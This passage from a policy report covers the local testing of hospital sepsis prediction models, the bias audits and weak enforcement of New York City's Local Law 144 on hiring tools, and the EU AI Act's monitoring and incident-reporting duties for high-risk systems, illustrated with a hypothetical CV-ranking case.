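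Alerts can also make the model look more accurate than it is. Wong and colleagues' definition treats an infection as suspected once staff have ordered a culture and given antibiotics. If an alert prompts those steps for a patient whose organs are failing from a cause other than infection, the records may show sepsis and a correct prediction.

In the worst case, a prediction comes true because people acted on it. For example, a model might predict that certain patients will die soon. Doctors then treat them less intensively, the patients die, and the model's AUROC stays high. *When accurate prediction models yield harmful self-fulfilling prophecies* shows that a model can cause such harm and still have good discrimination after release, and that a drop in discrimination can be a sign that the model is helping. The paper raises the possibility that such a benefit explains poor results like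 those of the 2021 Michigan study. A hospital therefore can't tell from a change in AUROC alone whether the model has become better or worse.

Wong and colleagues found that sepsis rates stayed close to historical levels after version 2 went live, which suggests that this feedback had a small effect on the 2026 results. However, the total could also have stayed level if the alerts prevented some cases and prompted diagnoses of others. Staff saw version 2's alerts while version 1 ran in the background, so any prompted diagnoses would have favoured version 2. The Boston test avoided the problem by running the model in silent mode, with its scores hidden from clinicians. Its per-stay AUROC of 0.86 falls within the range from the four live sites, so feedback probably does not explain most of version 2's good performance.

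A silent run before release is the cheapest protection, but it can't continue once staff depend on the alerts. After that, a hospital can compare the model's predictions with what clinicians did. When Wong and colleagues counted only predictions that came before the first order for antibiotics, a culture or a lactate test, the AUROC fell slightly, to between 0.80 and 0.90. The hospital can also introduce alerts ward by ward, in random order, and compare deaths and time to antibiotics. In *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*, Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) propose using causal inference, a set of statistical methods for estimating what would have happened without the treatment. These estimates depend on assumptions that a hospital can't fully check from its records.

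For outcomes that take longer to appear, *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* suggests measuring an earlier outcome instead, such as five-day survival for a model that predicts 30-day survival. Hospitals can also monitor the model's scores for shifts, much as banks do with the population stability index, but this check does not measure whether the alerts help patients.

### How many hospitals test their models

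Paige Nong and colleagues reported in *Health Affairs* in 2025 that about 65% of US hospitals used predictive models in 2023. Of those hospitals, 61% had tested their models for accuracy on their own patients and 44% had tested them for bias, according to the University of Minnesota School of Public Health.

Newer data show some improvement. In the 2024 survey, Chang and colleagues found that 71% of hospitals with predictive models had tested most or all of them for accuracy and 57% for bias, while 58% monitored most or all of them after release. Including hospitals that did so for only a few models raises the shares to 82%, 74% and 79%. The lower figures are the better guide, because a hospital that tested its scheduling model but not its sepsis model would count towards the higher ones. *Uptake of Generative AI Integrated With Electronic Health Records in US Hospitals* (Everson, Nong and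 Richwine, 2025) used the same survey and found that a third of hospitals using models did none of the three checks for most of their models.

Hospitals that belong to a larger system are much more likely to test their models than independent hospitals. In 2024, 76% of system hospitals had tested most or all models for accuracy, compared with 41% of independent hospitals. For bias, the figures were 62% and 31%. Independent hospitals did not share in the national improvement, as their accuracy figure was down from 44% in 2023. Small, rural and government-owned hospitals were also less likely to test their models.

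Limited money and staff explain part of this, but small hospitals also have too few sepsis cases to measure a model's sensitivity precisely. A hospital with 800 stays a year and a sepsis rate of 3% sees 24 cases. If the model catches 14 of them, its true sensitivity could plausibly be anywhere from about 40% to nearly 80%. Several small hospitals could pool their results, or a larger hospital with similar patients could share its methods, though each hospital would still need to check its own threshold.

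All these figures come from hospitals' own reports, and the survey included no questions about how good the tests were. The chief information officer typically answered for the hospital, and 15% of respondents did not know whether anyone had tested the models for accuracy.

Hospitals have also taken on newer systems that are harder to test. Richwine, Everson and Nong (2026), in *Generative AI adoption is more widespread than predictive AI at US hospitals*, found that the share of hospitals using generative AI rose from about 32% in 2024 to 77% in 2025. They used it most often to draft notes from conversations with patients. Pennic (2026), in *CCM and KLAS Research Report*, reported a survey of health systems in which 93% had deployed AI but fewer than half had a dedicated data environment for testing it.

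### Who is responsible

In the 2024 survey, three-quarters of hospitals said that several people or bodies were accountable for evaluating predictive models. The most common were a dedicated AI committee (66%) and department heads (60%). The American Hospital Association's *4 Actions to Close Hospitals’ Predictive AI Gap* (2025) recommends that hospitals adopt the three lines model, as banks do.

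Involving several groups helps if each has a distinct task. If a committee, two department heads and the IT office are all accountable for the sepsis model, each may assume that another is reading the alert logs. A well-run hospital might make its head of sepsis care the system owner, with the power to change the threshold or switch off the alerts. Data analysts outside that department would run the silent test, report sensitivity and PPV every month, and repeat the test after each vendor update. Nurses need a quick way to report useless alerts and missed cases, because they will notice both first. Internal auditors could pick 50 missed cases and check whether anyone had investigated them.

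Otherwise staff tend to deal with the problem informally. STAT reports that with version 1, doctors tuned out the alerts or hospitals turned them off. Switching off a bad tool is reasonable, but if doctors merely ignore it, the hospital still officially has a sepsis warning system even though they aren't using it.

### What regulators and accreditors expected in 2025 and 2026

US rules left most of the local testing to hospitals. From May 2025, a federal anti-discrimination rule required hospitals that take federal money to make reasonable efforts to identify decision tools that use characteristics such as race, sex or age, and to reduce the risk that these tools discriminate. Version 2 of the sepsis model uses age. The rule did not require hospitals to test a tool's overall accuracy.

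Another federal rule required developers of certified records software to give users information about their AI tools, according to the Association of Health Care Journalists' *Hospitals don’t always test AI for accuracy and bias, study says*. The information helps a hospital decide what to test, but in December 2025 the health department proposed removing the requirement. A hospital that depends on the information would be wise to require it in its contract with the developer.

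The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews some prediction tools as medical devices. In May 2026 Bayesian Health, a company that originated at Johns Hopkins University, announced FDA clearance for its sepsis tool. Clearance means that the FDA has examined the maker's evidence, a check many early tools never had, but it doesn't establish which threshold suits a particular hospital's wards. *A framework for safe, ethical, and trustworthy AI deployment and integration*, an October 2026 review of US rules, lists monitoring after release as one of four critical regulatory gaps. The EU's AI Act, by contrast, requires deployers of high-risk systems to monitor them.

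In September 2025, the Joint Commission, which accredits most US hospitals, and the Coalition for Health AI, an industry group, issued voluntary guidance advising hospitals to set up formal governance, assess AI tools for bias, monitor their performance and report safety problems confidentially. Certification rules followed. *U.S. Hospitals Race to Adapt as Generative AI Takes Hold* (Garewal, 2026) discusses them alongside a survey in which 81% of physicians reported using AI. Independent hospitals without data analysts would struggle to meet such expectations alone, and they are also the least likely to have tested their models so far.

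## New York City's Local Law 144: yearly bias audits of hiring tools

Since 5 July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which forbids employers to use certain hiring tools unless an independent auditor has tested them for bias within the past year. US hospitals, by contrast, mostly decide for themselves whether to test the models they buy. *Null Compliance* (2024), a study by Wright and colleagues, describes New York City as the first jurisdiction in the world to mandate bias audits of commercial algorithms.

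### What employers must do

The law applies to automated employment decision tools. These are programs that use machine learning, statistics or similar methods to score, rank or sort candidates for a job or promotion, and that "substantially assist or replace" the employer's judgement. Screening applications counts as a decision even if a person makes the final choice, but searching a database for people to invite does not, because they have not applied.

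The NYC Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, which enforces the law, explains employers' duties in *Automated Employment Decision Tools* (2023). An employer can rely on an audit for one year. The employer must publish a summary on its website with the audit's date, the source of the data, the results for each group and the date it began using the tool. Ten business days before using the tool, it must also tell candidates who live in the city which qualifications or characteristics the tool will assess. A general notice on its careers page is enough. The notice must explain how to request an accommodation under other laws, for instance for a disability, but Local Law 144 gives candidates no right to have a person assess them instead.

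Auditors are not independent if they work for the employer or the tool's vendor, if they helped to develop, distribute or use the tool, or if they have a direct or material indirect financial interest in either company. The department keeps no list of approved auditors, and the employer or vendor still chooses and pays the auditor.

A vendor may arrange an audit of its own tool, but the city holds only the employer responsible if no audit is done. Most employers rent these tools, and Wright and colleagues point out that neither the employer nor its auditor can typically inspect the vendor's model or training data.

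Fines run from $500 to $1,500 per violation per day. At the top rate, one violation lasting a year would cost $547,500. The law doesn't specify whether each tool, each job posting or each applicant counts as a separate violation, so employers can't easily estimate their potential fines. Rejected candidates cannot sue under this law.

### The impact ratio

The main figure in a bias audit is the impact ratio, which is a group's selection rate divided by the rate of the group with the highest one. Suppose a tool screens 180 candidates for an office job:

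| | Candidates | Selected | Selection rate | Impact ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Men | 100 | 40 | 0.40 | 0.40 / 0.40 = 1.00 |
| Women | 80 | 24 | 0.30 | 0.30 / 0.40 = 0.75 |

The auditor repeats the calculation for racial and ethnic groups and for combinations such as Hispanic women.

Local Law 144 sets no pass mark. An employer could publish a ratio of 0.75 and keep using the tool without breaching the law. The ratio may still matter under other laws that forbid discrimination. Under a federal guideline called the four-fifths rule, US agencies generally regard a selection rate below 80% of the highest group's rate as evidence of adverse impact. The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), which enforces federal law against discrimination at work, describes this as a rule of thumb, so a ratio of 0.75 could raise concerns about discrimination but would not be conclusive.

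In a group this small, selecting two more women would have raised the ratio to 0.81. If the tool treated men and women alike, chance would produce a gap at least as large as the one in the table about one time in six. With ten times as many candidates and the same selection rates, chance would almost never produce such a gap. The department has set no requirement for statistical significance, so readers of a summary have to judge from the number of candidates whether chance could explain a gap.

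Many tools give a score instead of a yes or no. For these, the auditor compares the share of each group that scores above the median for the whole sample, though the employer may use the scores very differently. Suppose 100 men and 100 women apply, and 52 men and 48 women score above the median. The impact ratio is 0.48 / 0.52 = 0.92. If the employer interviews only the 20 highest scorers, and 14 of them are men, the ratio for interviews is 0.06 / 0.14 = 0.43, but the law does not require the audit to include this figure.

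The required audit also covers only sex, race and ethnicity. *Auditing the Audits* (Gerchick, Encarnación et al., 2025) cites earlier research that found industry lobbying influenced the omission of disability, age and pregnancy. The EEOC's first settlement over algorithmic hiring bias, in 2023, concerned software that rejected older applicants. A tool that did the same today could have perfect impact ratios for sex and race.

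The ratio also doesn't show whether the tool picks people who can do the job. A tool that chose candidates at random would have a ratio close to 1 in a large audit but would be useless to the employer. Burrows (2026), a former chair of the EEOC, argues in *A Labor Day Prescription for Preserving Fair Employment in the Digital Age* that the question for any screening device under civil rights law is "does it actually measure what the job requires?" An employer could check this by comparing the tool's scores with the later performance of the people it hired, much as a bank compares forecasts with defaults, though like the bank it would have no such data on the people it turned away.

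### Searching for the audits

In autumn 2023, a few months after enforcement began, Wright and colleagues trained 155 Cornell University students to look for audits and notices as a job seeker would. The students searched the websites of 391 employers and their pages on LinkedIn and Indeed, spending up to 30 minutes on each employer. The researchers then checked the students' findings and emailed employers to ask about anything they had missed, and found two more audits this way.

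| Employers | Number | Posted an audit | Posted a notice |
|---|---|---|---|
| With jobs open in New York City | 267 | 14 (5%) | 12 (4%) |
| Without | 124 | 4 (3%) | 1 (1%) |
| All | 391 | 18 (5%) | 13 (3%) |

Only 11 employers had posted both documents. The sample came largely from companies that hire Cornell graduates, so it provides little evidence about shops or warehouses. The students did not apply for jobs, so they could not see notices that employers email only to applicants.

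The figures don't show that 95% of these employers broke the law, because the law doesn't cover every use of a hiring tool. It applies only if the employer relies on the tool's output alone, gives the output more weight than any other factor, or uses it to overrule other conclusions, including a person's. Suppose two companies rent the same CV-scoring program. The first gives the score 50% of the weight, a recruiter's reading of the CV 30% and a written test 20%. The second gives the score 40% and the recruiter 45%, and never lets the score overrule anyone. Only the first company needs an audit. Each company decides for itself whether the law applies, and nobody outside can see the weights.

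An employer without a posted audit may have no tool, or a tool it considers exempt. It may also never have heard of the law, still be looking for an auditor, or have an audit that its lawyers advised it not to publish. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance". Outsiders can count the employers that comply but can't tell how many of the rest are breaking the law. Of the 26 employers that answered the researchers' email, 23 said the law did not apply to them. One employer posted an audit with a disclaimer that the law didn't cover its tool.

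The city could remove much of this uncertainty by requiring every large employer to declare whether it uses a hiring tool and to explain any exemption it claims. An inspector could then check whether the declaration was true, which isn't possible when an employer says nothing.

### What the published audits contain

Gerchick and colleagues, from the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) and three universities, spent hundreds of hours collecting every audit they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024. They found 116 audits in 44 reports. Nearly all companies in the Fortune 500, the largest US companies by revenue, use some software to handle job applications, but the audits covered about 2% of them.

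In 53% of the audits, at least one impact ratio was below 0.8. All the low ratios came from comparisons by race, or by race and sex together. Wright and colleagues had found that only nine of 386 ratios in the first batch of reports were below 0.8. The two results differ less than they seem to, because an audit may contain dozens of ratios and one low ratio is enough to include it in the 53%.

Tools in use may well do worse than the published figures suggest. In interviews for a companion study, auditors estimated that many of the tools on the market, perhaps most, have an impact ratio below four-fifths for some group. Several auditors had clients who paid for an audit and then declined to post it. These employers have a motive to withhold audits, since a fine under Local Law 144 may cost them less than a discrimination case that relies on their published figures. Wright and colleagues also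 learned of one employer that had taken down an audit with low ratios, though it may have stopped using the tool in New York.

Missing data are a larger problem than the low ratios. Many applicants don't state their race or sex, and the department forbids auditors to infer it. For this reason, 83% of the audits left some applicants out of the calculations, and in several audits these applicants outnumbered those whose details the auditor had.

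Gerchick and colleagues calculated how much missing demographic data could change an audit's results. Suppose another 20 candidates for the office job had not stated their sex. If all 20 were women and the tool rejected every one, the women's selection rate would be 24 / 100 = 0.24. If it selected every one, the rate would be 44 / 100 = 0.44. With the men's rate held at 0.40, the impact ratio could be anywhere from 0.60 to 1.10. Applying this method to the published audits, the researchers found that 70% of the ratios could have been below 0.8. That is a worst case, because the people with missing data are unlikely to all belong to one group. When the researchers assumed that these people resembled the other applicants, the share fell to 28%, which is still high for audits that employers cite as evidence of fairness.

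The rules themselves allow some of the other weaknesses:

- An auditor may leave out any group that makes up less than 2% of the data. With 10,000 applicants, that could mean 199 people. In Wright and colleagues' sample, auditors omitted a fifth of the ratios on this ground, mostly those of Indigenous groups.
- Employers that use the same tool may pool their data. One that supplied 50 records to a pool of 50,000 could post the pooled result, although it would contain almost no information about how that employer uses the tool.
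- An auditor who considers the real data too few may use test data, for which the department has set no standards. Some auditors generated applicants' scores with a random number generator. An audit of that sort can't detect bias in the tool.

Results are also hard to track over time. The researchers could find a 2024 successor for only 13 of the 25 reports from 2023, and some employers had replaced the old audit with the new one. Gerchick and colleagues recommend that employers send each audit to the enforcing agency, which would keep them all on a public website. The agency could then also see which employers were overdue for their next audit.

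### The Comptroller's audit of the city

In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller, whose office audits state and local government, published an audit of how the department had enforced the law from July 2023 to June 2025. The auditors judged the enforcement system ineffective, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The department had found one problem when it reviewed the published bias audits of 32 companies, whereas the state's auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential problems.

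Timko and Schmidt report in *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements* that the 17 potential breaches concerned the quality of the audits, the auditors' independence, the data and methods, and public posting. They work for DCI, a consulting firm that carries out Local Law 144 audits and so stands to gain from stricter enforcement. Nobody has fully investigated the potential breaches, and one company may account for several. Even so, the department's reviewers found only one, which suggests that they were not checking the documents closely.

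The choice of companies limits both counts. The department took its 32 companies from lists of employers with published audits, compiled by researchers at Cornell and the ACLU. An employer that used a tool but published no audit could not be on those lists, so the department could only find flaws in published audits.

According to DLA Piper, the department decided whether companies had complied without using its formal investigation workbook or its agreement with the city's Office of Technology and Innovation for technical help. Those who gave the department this job are partly to blame. In *Testimony of Commissioner Vilda Vera Mayuga* (Mayuga, 2025), the department's head at the time told the City Council that it was not expert in AI or discrimination and had received no new resources for this law.

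### Why almost nobody complained

The department relied mainly on complaints to find breaches, and it received two complaints about hiring tools over the two years, according to the Comptroller's audit as reported in Hoodline's *Queens Council Member Pushes AI Watchdog To Stop Algorithms* (2026). Mayuga had mentioned the lack of complaints in her testimony, just before describing the department's "education-first approach".

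One reason for the low number is that complaints got lost. State auditors posing as complainants called 311, the city's general hotline, and three-quarters of their calls never reached the department. Timko and Schmidt add that staff often sent callers to other agencies, and in one case told the caller to complain to the employer accused of breaking the law. The website also lacked clear instructions for this type of complaint.

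But lost calls probably explain only a small part of the low number of complaints. If real callers fared as badly as the test callers, two complaints would imply about eight attempts in two years, in a city with millions of workers. Presumably, most people with grounds for complaint never tried to file one.

Candidates would have had trouble knowing they had grounds to complain. The department's guide asks complainants for the name and type of the tool, any notice they received and an explanation of the suspected violation. A candidate who received no notice will seldom know that a tool was used, let alone its name. Using a tool in secret is therefore the most basic breach but one of the least likely to produce a complaint.

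An individual applicant cannot easily detect bias either. In the office job example, the tool selected 24 women and rejected 56. It would have selected 32 women if it had chosen them at the same rate as men, but none of the 56 can tell whether she would have been one of the additional eight. A rejection is an ordinary response to a job application, so it doesn't alert her to a problem the way an unanswered letter alerts a borrower.

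Complaints are still worth collecting because they take little effort and sometimes reveal problems that inspectors wouldn't think to look for. But a low number of complaints is weak evidence that employers are complying. To find employers that have disclosed nothing, an agency has to investigate, for example by asking vendors for lists of their New York customers or asking a random sample of large employers which hiring tools they use.

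It is less clear how far the department can compel answers. Wright and colleagues wrote that the law gave it no power to investigate on its own initiative, while the state's auditors concluded that it could act without a complaint but rarely did. The auditors are right at least about public websites, which anyone may read. WilmerHale also wrote in *Don't Try This in New York City* (2026) that the department's commissioner can issue subpoenas, but its account mostly concerns consumer protection.

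### The city's reply, and enforcement since

The department replied that it saw no evidence of widespread non-compliance and that it relied on complaints because its resources were limited. It accepted ten of the Comptroller's 13 recommendations in full and one in part. Staff would receive training on complaints and track them from start to finish. They would also consult the technology office, review bias audits more thoroughly and check whether employers renewed them each year.

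According to Timko and Schmidt, the department declined to study why so few people complained, to set up a process for finding breaches without complaints, or to fully investigate the potential violations the auditors had found. These refusals weaken the first part of its reply, because an agency that learns of breaches mainly through complaints, and receives only two, would see little evidence of non-compliance even if it were common.

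There appears to have been little enforcement of Local Law 144. Gerchick and colleagues knew of no enforcement action when they published in June 2025, and the Comptroller described such actions as rare. In August 2026, the Washington Legal Foundation's *Regulating AI in Employment Decisions* warned employers not to mistake "quiet enforcement activity" for low risk.

WilmerHale reports that the department's new commissioner, Sam Levine, came from the Federal Trade Commission with a reputation for aggressive enforcement, and that the mayor has given the department more money, more staff and a research and analytics division. The law firm advises companies to list their hiring tools before the department contacts them. In autumn 2026 Levine set out an AI strategy that emphasises enforcing existing laws, according to The Chief's *As AI threatens workers, NYC moves towards regulation and protections*.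 Local Law 144 would be an obvious place to start, because the Comptroller has already given the department 17 leads.

A bill from May 2026 would create an AI oversight office within the department, with an online complaint portal and the power to recommend enforcement. The portal would fix the problem of misdirected calls, but it would not help applicants who don't know that a tool has assessed them.

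The Comptroller's office has also examined how the city governs its own use of AI. In a follow-up audit dated 27 August 2026, it found that the Office of Technology and Innovation had only partly carried out each of the three recommendations from a 2023 audit, according to Smart Cities Dive. The technology office had not finished its requirements for approving AI tools or its procedures for monitoring their accuracy and bias.

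City & State's *State audit finds room for improvement in NYC's AI governance* (2026) adds that the city had no complete inventory of its AI tools, relied on agencies to report their own, and lacked a formal process for complaints from the public. City agencies therefore decide what to disclose, much as private employers do under Local Law 144. The technology office replied that its latest annual report listed a record number of tools. A new Office of Algorithmic Accountability, which is to assess agencies' tools and set up a complaints process, was due by June 2026. In July, City Hall said that the work was moving ahead and that the budget included six posts. The department has promised to consult the same technology office about employers' hiring tools.

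Other states have taken different approaches from New York City's. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has a discriminatory effect, audited or not, and required them to tell employees when they use AI in decisions such as promotion. Connecticut's law, which takes effect in October 2027, requires detailed notices but no bias audit. The Washington Legal Foundation notes that Connecticut's courts may consider an employer's own bias testing in discrimination cases. This gives employers there some reason to test their tools and keep good records, whereas employers in New York City may find it safer to conclude that the law does not apply to them.

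## The EU AI Act: monitoring and incident reports for high-risk systems

High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act include those that sort job applications, score borrowers or mark exams, according to the European Commission's *AI Act*. New York City requires one bias audit a year for a hiring tool, while the EU's rules cover the tool's whole life and divide the work between the provider, the deployer and public authorities. Most of these duties start on 2 December 2027 for recruitment systems, because the EU postponed them in July 2026.

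### One recruitment system, from design to release

In February 2028, a hypothetical Dutch software company releases a program that ranks CVs. Its customers are 120 employers in five EU countries, including a German retailer. Under the Act, the company is the provider and each employer is a deployer.

Article 17 requires the provider to run a quality management system of written policies, procedures and instructions. The article lists 13 elements, including testing, data management, monitoring after release and incident reporting. The last is an accountability framework, which sets out the responsibilities of managers and other staff for the other 12. The Dutch company could make its head of data science responsible for fairness tests, a product manager for approving updates and a compliance officer for incident reports. An authority could then see who was responsible for testing an update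 that was released untested. The Act doesn't require the three lines model or an internal audit department, and a small provider may run a simpler system.

To test for bias, the company needs data that many applicants would rather not give. In New York, missing data of this kind undermined many of the published audits. The amended Act lets providers process sensitive data, such as ethnic origin, where this is strictly necessary to find and correct bias. The provider must first establish that other data, including synthetic data, would not be enough. It may not pass the sensitive data on, and must delete them once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends.

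The program must also record events automatically. For a CV ranker, useful logs would include the model version, each applicant's score and any recruiter override. The provider and the employer must each keep the logs they control for at least six months. That minimum is short for detecting problems, because if a pattern takes a year to notice, the company may already have deleted the logs from when it began.

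Before release, the provider carries out a conformity assessment, a check of the system against the Act's requirements. For a recruitment system, the provider does this itself under Article 43. It verifies its quality management system, examines the technical documentation and confirms that the design process and monitoring plan match that documentation. It then signs a declaration of conformity, applies the CE mark and enters the system in an EU database. Of the high-risk uses listed in Annex III, only biometric systems, such as face recognition, may need an outside assessor.

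This is weaker than the independent checks on US banks' models and New York's hiring tools, because the CV ranker's developers could assess it themselves. The main safeguard is that a market surveillance authority can later demand the documentation and impose a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover.

### The employer's oversight and the provider's monitoring

Article 26 sets out the deployer's duties. The retailer must follow the provider's instructions, tell applicants that it uses the system, assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority, and monitor the system. If the retailer has reason to think the system endangers health, safety or fundamental rights even when staff use it as instructed, it must suspend use and warn the provider and the authority without undue delay.

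On 3 April 2028 the provider updates the model. The new version marks down CVs with a gap of a year or more, which disadvantages people returning from parental leave, most of whom are women. On 8 May a recruiter at the retailer happens to read some low-ranked CVs and finds several strong applicants with such gaps. Her manager, who is in charge of oversight, suspends the ranking the same day. He spends four days checking the pattern, then writes to the provider and the authority on 12 May.

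The retailer was lucky, because recruiters use a CV ranker to avoid reading the lowest-ranked CVs. For its oversight to work, an employer should have someone read a random sample of those CVs every week.

Article 72 of the EU AI Act requires the provider of a high-risk system to collect, document and analyse data on the system's performance throughout its lifetime, and to use that data to check whether the system still meets the Act's requirements. The provider must describe how it will do this in a post-market monitoring plan, which forms part of the technical documentation.

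Suppose each employer receives 40 applications a month from people with long gaps, and the old version shortlisted 20% of them. If the update cuts this to 14%, the number shortlisted at one employer falls from eight to five or six, which could easily be chance. Across all 120 employers, the number falls from 960 to 672, a drop too large to be chance. A provider that compared these totals before and after each update would have found the fault within weeks. Pooling results would also have helped the provider of the lender's complaint tool.

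The provider can only do this if the employers send it the figures. Article 72 mentions data from deployers but doesn't specify which data they must supply, and Article 26 requires them to inform the provider "where relevant". The provider should therefore specify in each contract what the employer will send and how often.

### Reporting a serious incident

Under the Act, a serious incident is an incident or malfunction that directly or indirectly leads to death or serious harm to health, serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure, a breach of EU law protecting fundamental rights, or serious harm to property or the environment. Discrimination against women in hiring could qualify as such a breach, even though nobody is physically hurt.

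Article 73 requires the provider to report as soon as it has established that the system caused the incident, or that this is reasonably likely. The text in artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 73* also sets final deadlines:

| Incident | Latest date for the report |
|---|---|
| Widespread infringement, or disruption of critical infrastructure | 2 days after becoming aware |
| Death | 10 days after becoming aware |
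| Any other serious incident | 15 days after becoming aware |

The Dutch company learns of the problem on 12 May, so the ordinary deadline would be 27 May. But a widespread infringement has a two-day deadline, and the term includes the same unlawful practice by one operator in at least three EU countries at once. With customers in five countries, the company may have only until 14 May. The deadline could be earlier still, because it runs from the day on which the provider "or, where applicable, the deployer" becomes aware. If the retailer's knowledge counts, the two days began on 8 May and ended on 10 May, before the provider knew of the problem.

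The provider's safest course is to report at once. Article 73 allows an incomplete first report, followed by a full one.

The provider must then investigate without delay, assess the risk and correct the fault. Under the Act, it may not alter the system during the investigation in a way that could obscure the cause until it has informed the authorities. Immediately restoring the March version could do this, so the engineers should first save an exact copy of the April version and tell the authority. The retailer can stop using the ranking in the meantime so that it does not affect more applicants.

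The authority has seven days from receiving the report to take appropriate measures. It must notify the Commission immediately and, in a case like this one, inform the national bodies that protect fundamental rights. The report would go to the Commission's AI Office instead if the Dutch company, or another company in its group, had also built the general-purpose model that the program uses. Developers of such models have separate reporting duties. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that these duties covered a 2026 incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face but may not cover future ones.

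Incident reporting depends on somebody recognising the incident. A low rank on a list of applicants is less likely to be noticed than a death or a power cut. Providers also have an incentive to delay accepting that their system caused an incident, because reporting it can lead to an investigation.

### What applies in December 2026

The amending law is the European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI. For a recruitment system, the dates are now as follows:

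| Rule | Start |
|---|---|
| Bans on certain practices, such as emotion recognition at work | 2 February 2025 |
| Measures to support staff's understanding of AI | 2 February 2025, in weaker form since July 2026 |
| Enforcement powers of market surveillance authorities | 2 August 2026 |
| Quality management, logs and deployers' duties (Articles 12, 17, 19 and 26) | 2 December 2027 |
| Monitoring and incident reports (Articles 72 and 73) | 2 August 2026 on paper, but probably no effect before 2 December 2027 |

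For high-risk AI in products that other EU safety laws cover, such as medical devices, the postponed duties start on 2 August 2028.

The last row of the table follows from the Omnibus postponing only the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Articles 72 and 73 are in a later chapter, so the general start date of 2 August 2026 still applies to them. Digital Policy Alert's *Performance monitoring requirement for high-risk AI systems* accordingly treats both articles as having applied to AI in some regulated products since August.

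This probably has little effect yet, because the postponed sections include both the rules that decide which systems are high-risk and the requirements that Article 72 monitoring is supposed to check. The Omnibus also contains a grace period that exempts high-risk systems already on the market when the postponed rules start, unless their design changes significantly after that. The grace period covers every recruitment system on sale in December 2026. Providers are therefore unlikely to face an enforceable duty to report this month, though the legislators could have avoided the doubt by naming the two articles in the postponement.

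The grace period could last for years. It depends on when the provider first put that type and model on the market, so the provider can go on selling identical copies after December 2027 with no new duties. Providers and deployers of systems meant for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 in any case, but there is no final date for private employers. Providers therefore have a reason to release early and then avoid major redesigns, including ones that would make the system fairer.

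The European Union attributed the delay to harmonised standards and national authorities not being in place on time. European standards bodies write these technical standards at the Commission's request. Once the EU publishes a reference to a standard in its Official Journal, a provider that follows the standard is presumed to meet the requirements it covers. The standards bodies were still writing the standards for the AI Act in July 2026, according to Data Protection Report's *The EU AI Act when does it become enforceable now* (2026).

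The Commission's guidance is late too. The Commission was supposed to publish guidance on Article 73 by August 2025, but published only a draft that September (European Commission, *Commission issues draft guidance and reporting template on serious AI incidents*, 2025). Latham & Watkins expected the final version to apply from 2 August 2026 (*European Commission publishes draft guidance reporting serious AI incidents*). It had still not appeared in late July 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*, and the guidelines on which systems are high-risk also existed only as a draft.

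The original Act provided for a binding template for the monitoring plan. The Omnibus replaced it with guidance and a voluntary template, due by 2 September 2027, to give providers more flexibility. The duties start three months after that date, which leaves very little time to arrange data from 120 employers. A provider would do better to start with the text of Article 72 instead of waiting for the template.

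Some countries also have no authority to enforce the rules. The Future of Privacy Forum found that only Cyprus, Ireland, Italy, Latvia and Lithuania had fully notified the Commission of their contact points almost a year after the deadline for appointing authorities. Luxembourg, Slovenia and Spain had done so provisionally. *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026) reported that in November civil society groups urged EU leaders to support full enforcement of the Act.

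### What an ISO/IEC 42001 certificate shows

While they wait for the European standards, many providers can show a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001. This international standard, published in December 2023, describes an AI management system, which is the set of policies, roles and procedures an organisation uses to govern its AI. The organisation decides which parts of its business to include, assesses the risks and selects controls from a list, giving reasons for any it leaves out. A certification body then reads the documents, interviews staff, checks a sample of records and returns for regular checks.

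A certificate is good evidence that a process exists, some evidence that staff follow it, and little evidence that the system behaves acceptably. Suppose the Dutch company's procedure requires an impact assessment before every major update, and staff completed one before 3 April without thinking of career gaps. The certifier could find that the company had followed its procedure even though the program was marking down parents.

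An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate doesn't prove compliance with the Act. The Commission has not given the standard harmonised status, so it creates no presumption of conformity. The standard applies to organisations, whereas the Act also sets requirements for each high-risk system, such as accuracy, logging and human oversight. Organisations also manage risk under ISO/IEC 42001 largely according to their own objectives, while the Act protects other people's health, safety and rights. European standards bodies have drafted a separate standard, prEN 18286, for the quality management system required by Article 17.

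The hardest part of the work is turning words like "accuracy" and "fairness" into measurable criteria. Galdon Clavell and colleagues point out that both the Act and ISO/IEC 42001 assume that someone can do this, but give little guidance on how. The Dutch company would still have to decide how large a gap in shortlisting rates to tolerate. However, a certified company can reuse its procedures and records for Article 17.

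### A study of 480 public incidents

Since the duties have hardly begun, there is little direct evidence of how well providers monitor their systems. Mumtaz, Noor and Mumtaz (2026), in *Post-Deployment Accountability in AI Governance*, looked for indirect evidence in the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reports about AI failures. They started with 1,365 incidents, kept those from 2020 to 2026 that were relevant to governance after release, and removed scams, deliberate misuse, misinformation and copyright disputes, which left 480.

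A program searched the reports for keywords and combined them with data about each incident, such as its severity and who detected it. It then rated each incident as compliant, partially compliant or non-compliant with each rule, or as having insufficient evidence. For Article 72, it used keywords about monitoring and how the incident was detected. The study found no evidence of the required monitoring in 77.1% of incidents. Companies detected only 24 of the 480 incidents (5%) through their own monitoring, while journalists, users, researchers, regulators and court cases revealed the rest.

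The 77.1% figure describes what the reports contain. A journalist who describes a wrongful arrest after a faulty face match has little reason to mention the provider's monitoring plan, and may never have seen it. Keyword searches also produce errors, since "the company monitored the system" and "nobody monitored the system" both contain "monitored". Mumtaz and colleagues acknowledge that their coding is no substitute for a legal assessment, and leave a comparison with experts' ratings to future research.

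These incidents also could not have breached Article 72, because the study appeared in May 2026, before the earliest date on which the article could apply. Many of them happened outside the EU, and some involved systems that the Act would not class as high-risk. The researchers judged that the EU's data protection law applied to only 219 of the 480 incidents, but they rated all 480 under Article 72.

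Their most striking result compares the incidents by who detected them:

| Detected by | Incidents | At least partially compliant with Article 72 | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| The company's own monitoring | 24 | 21 | 87.5% |
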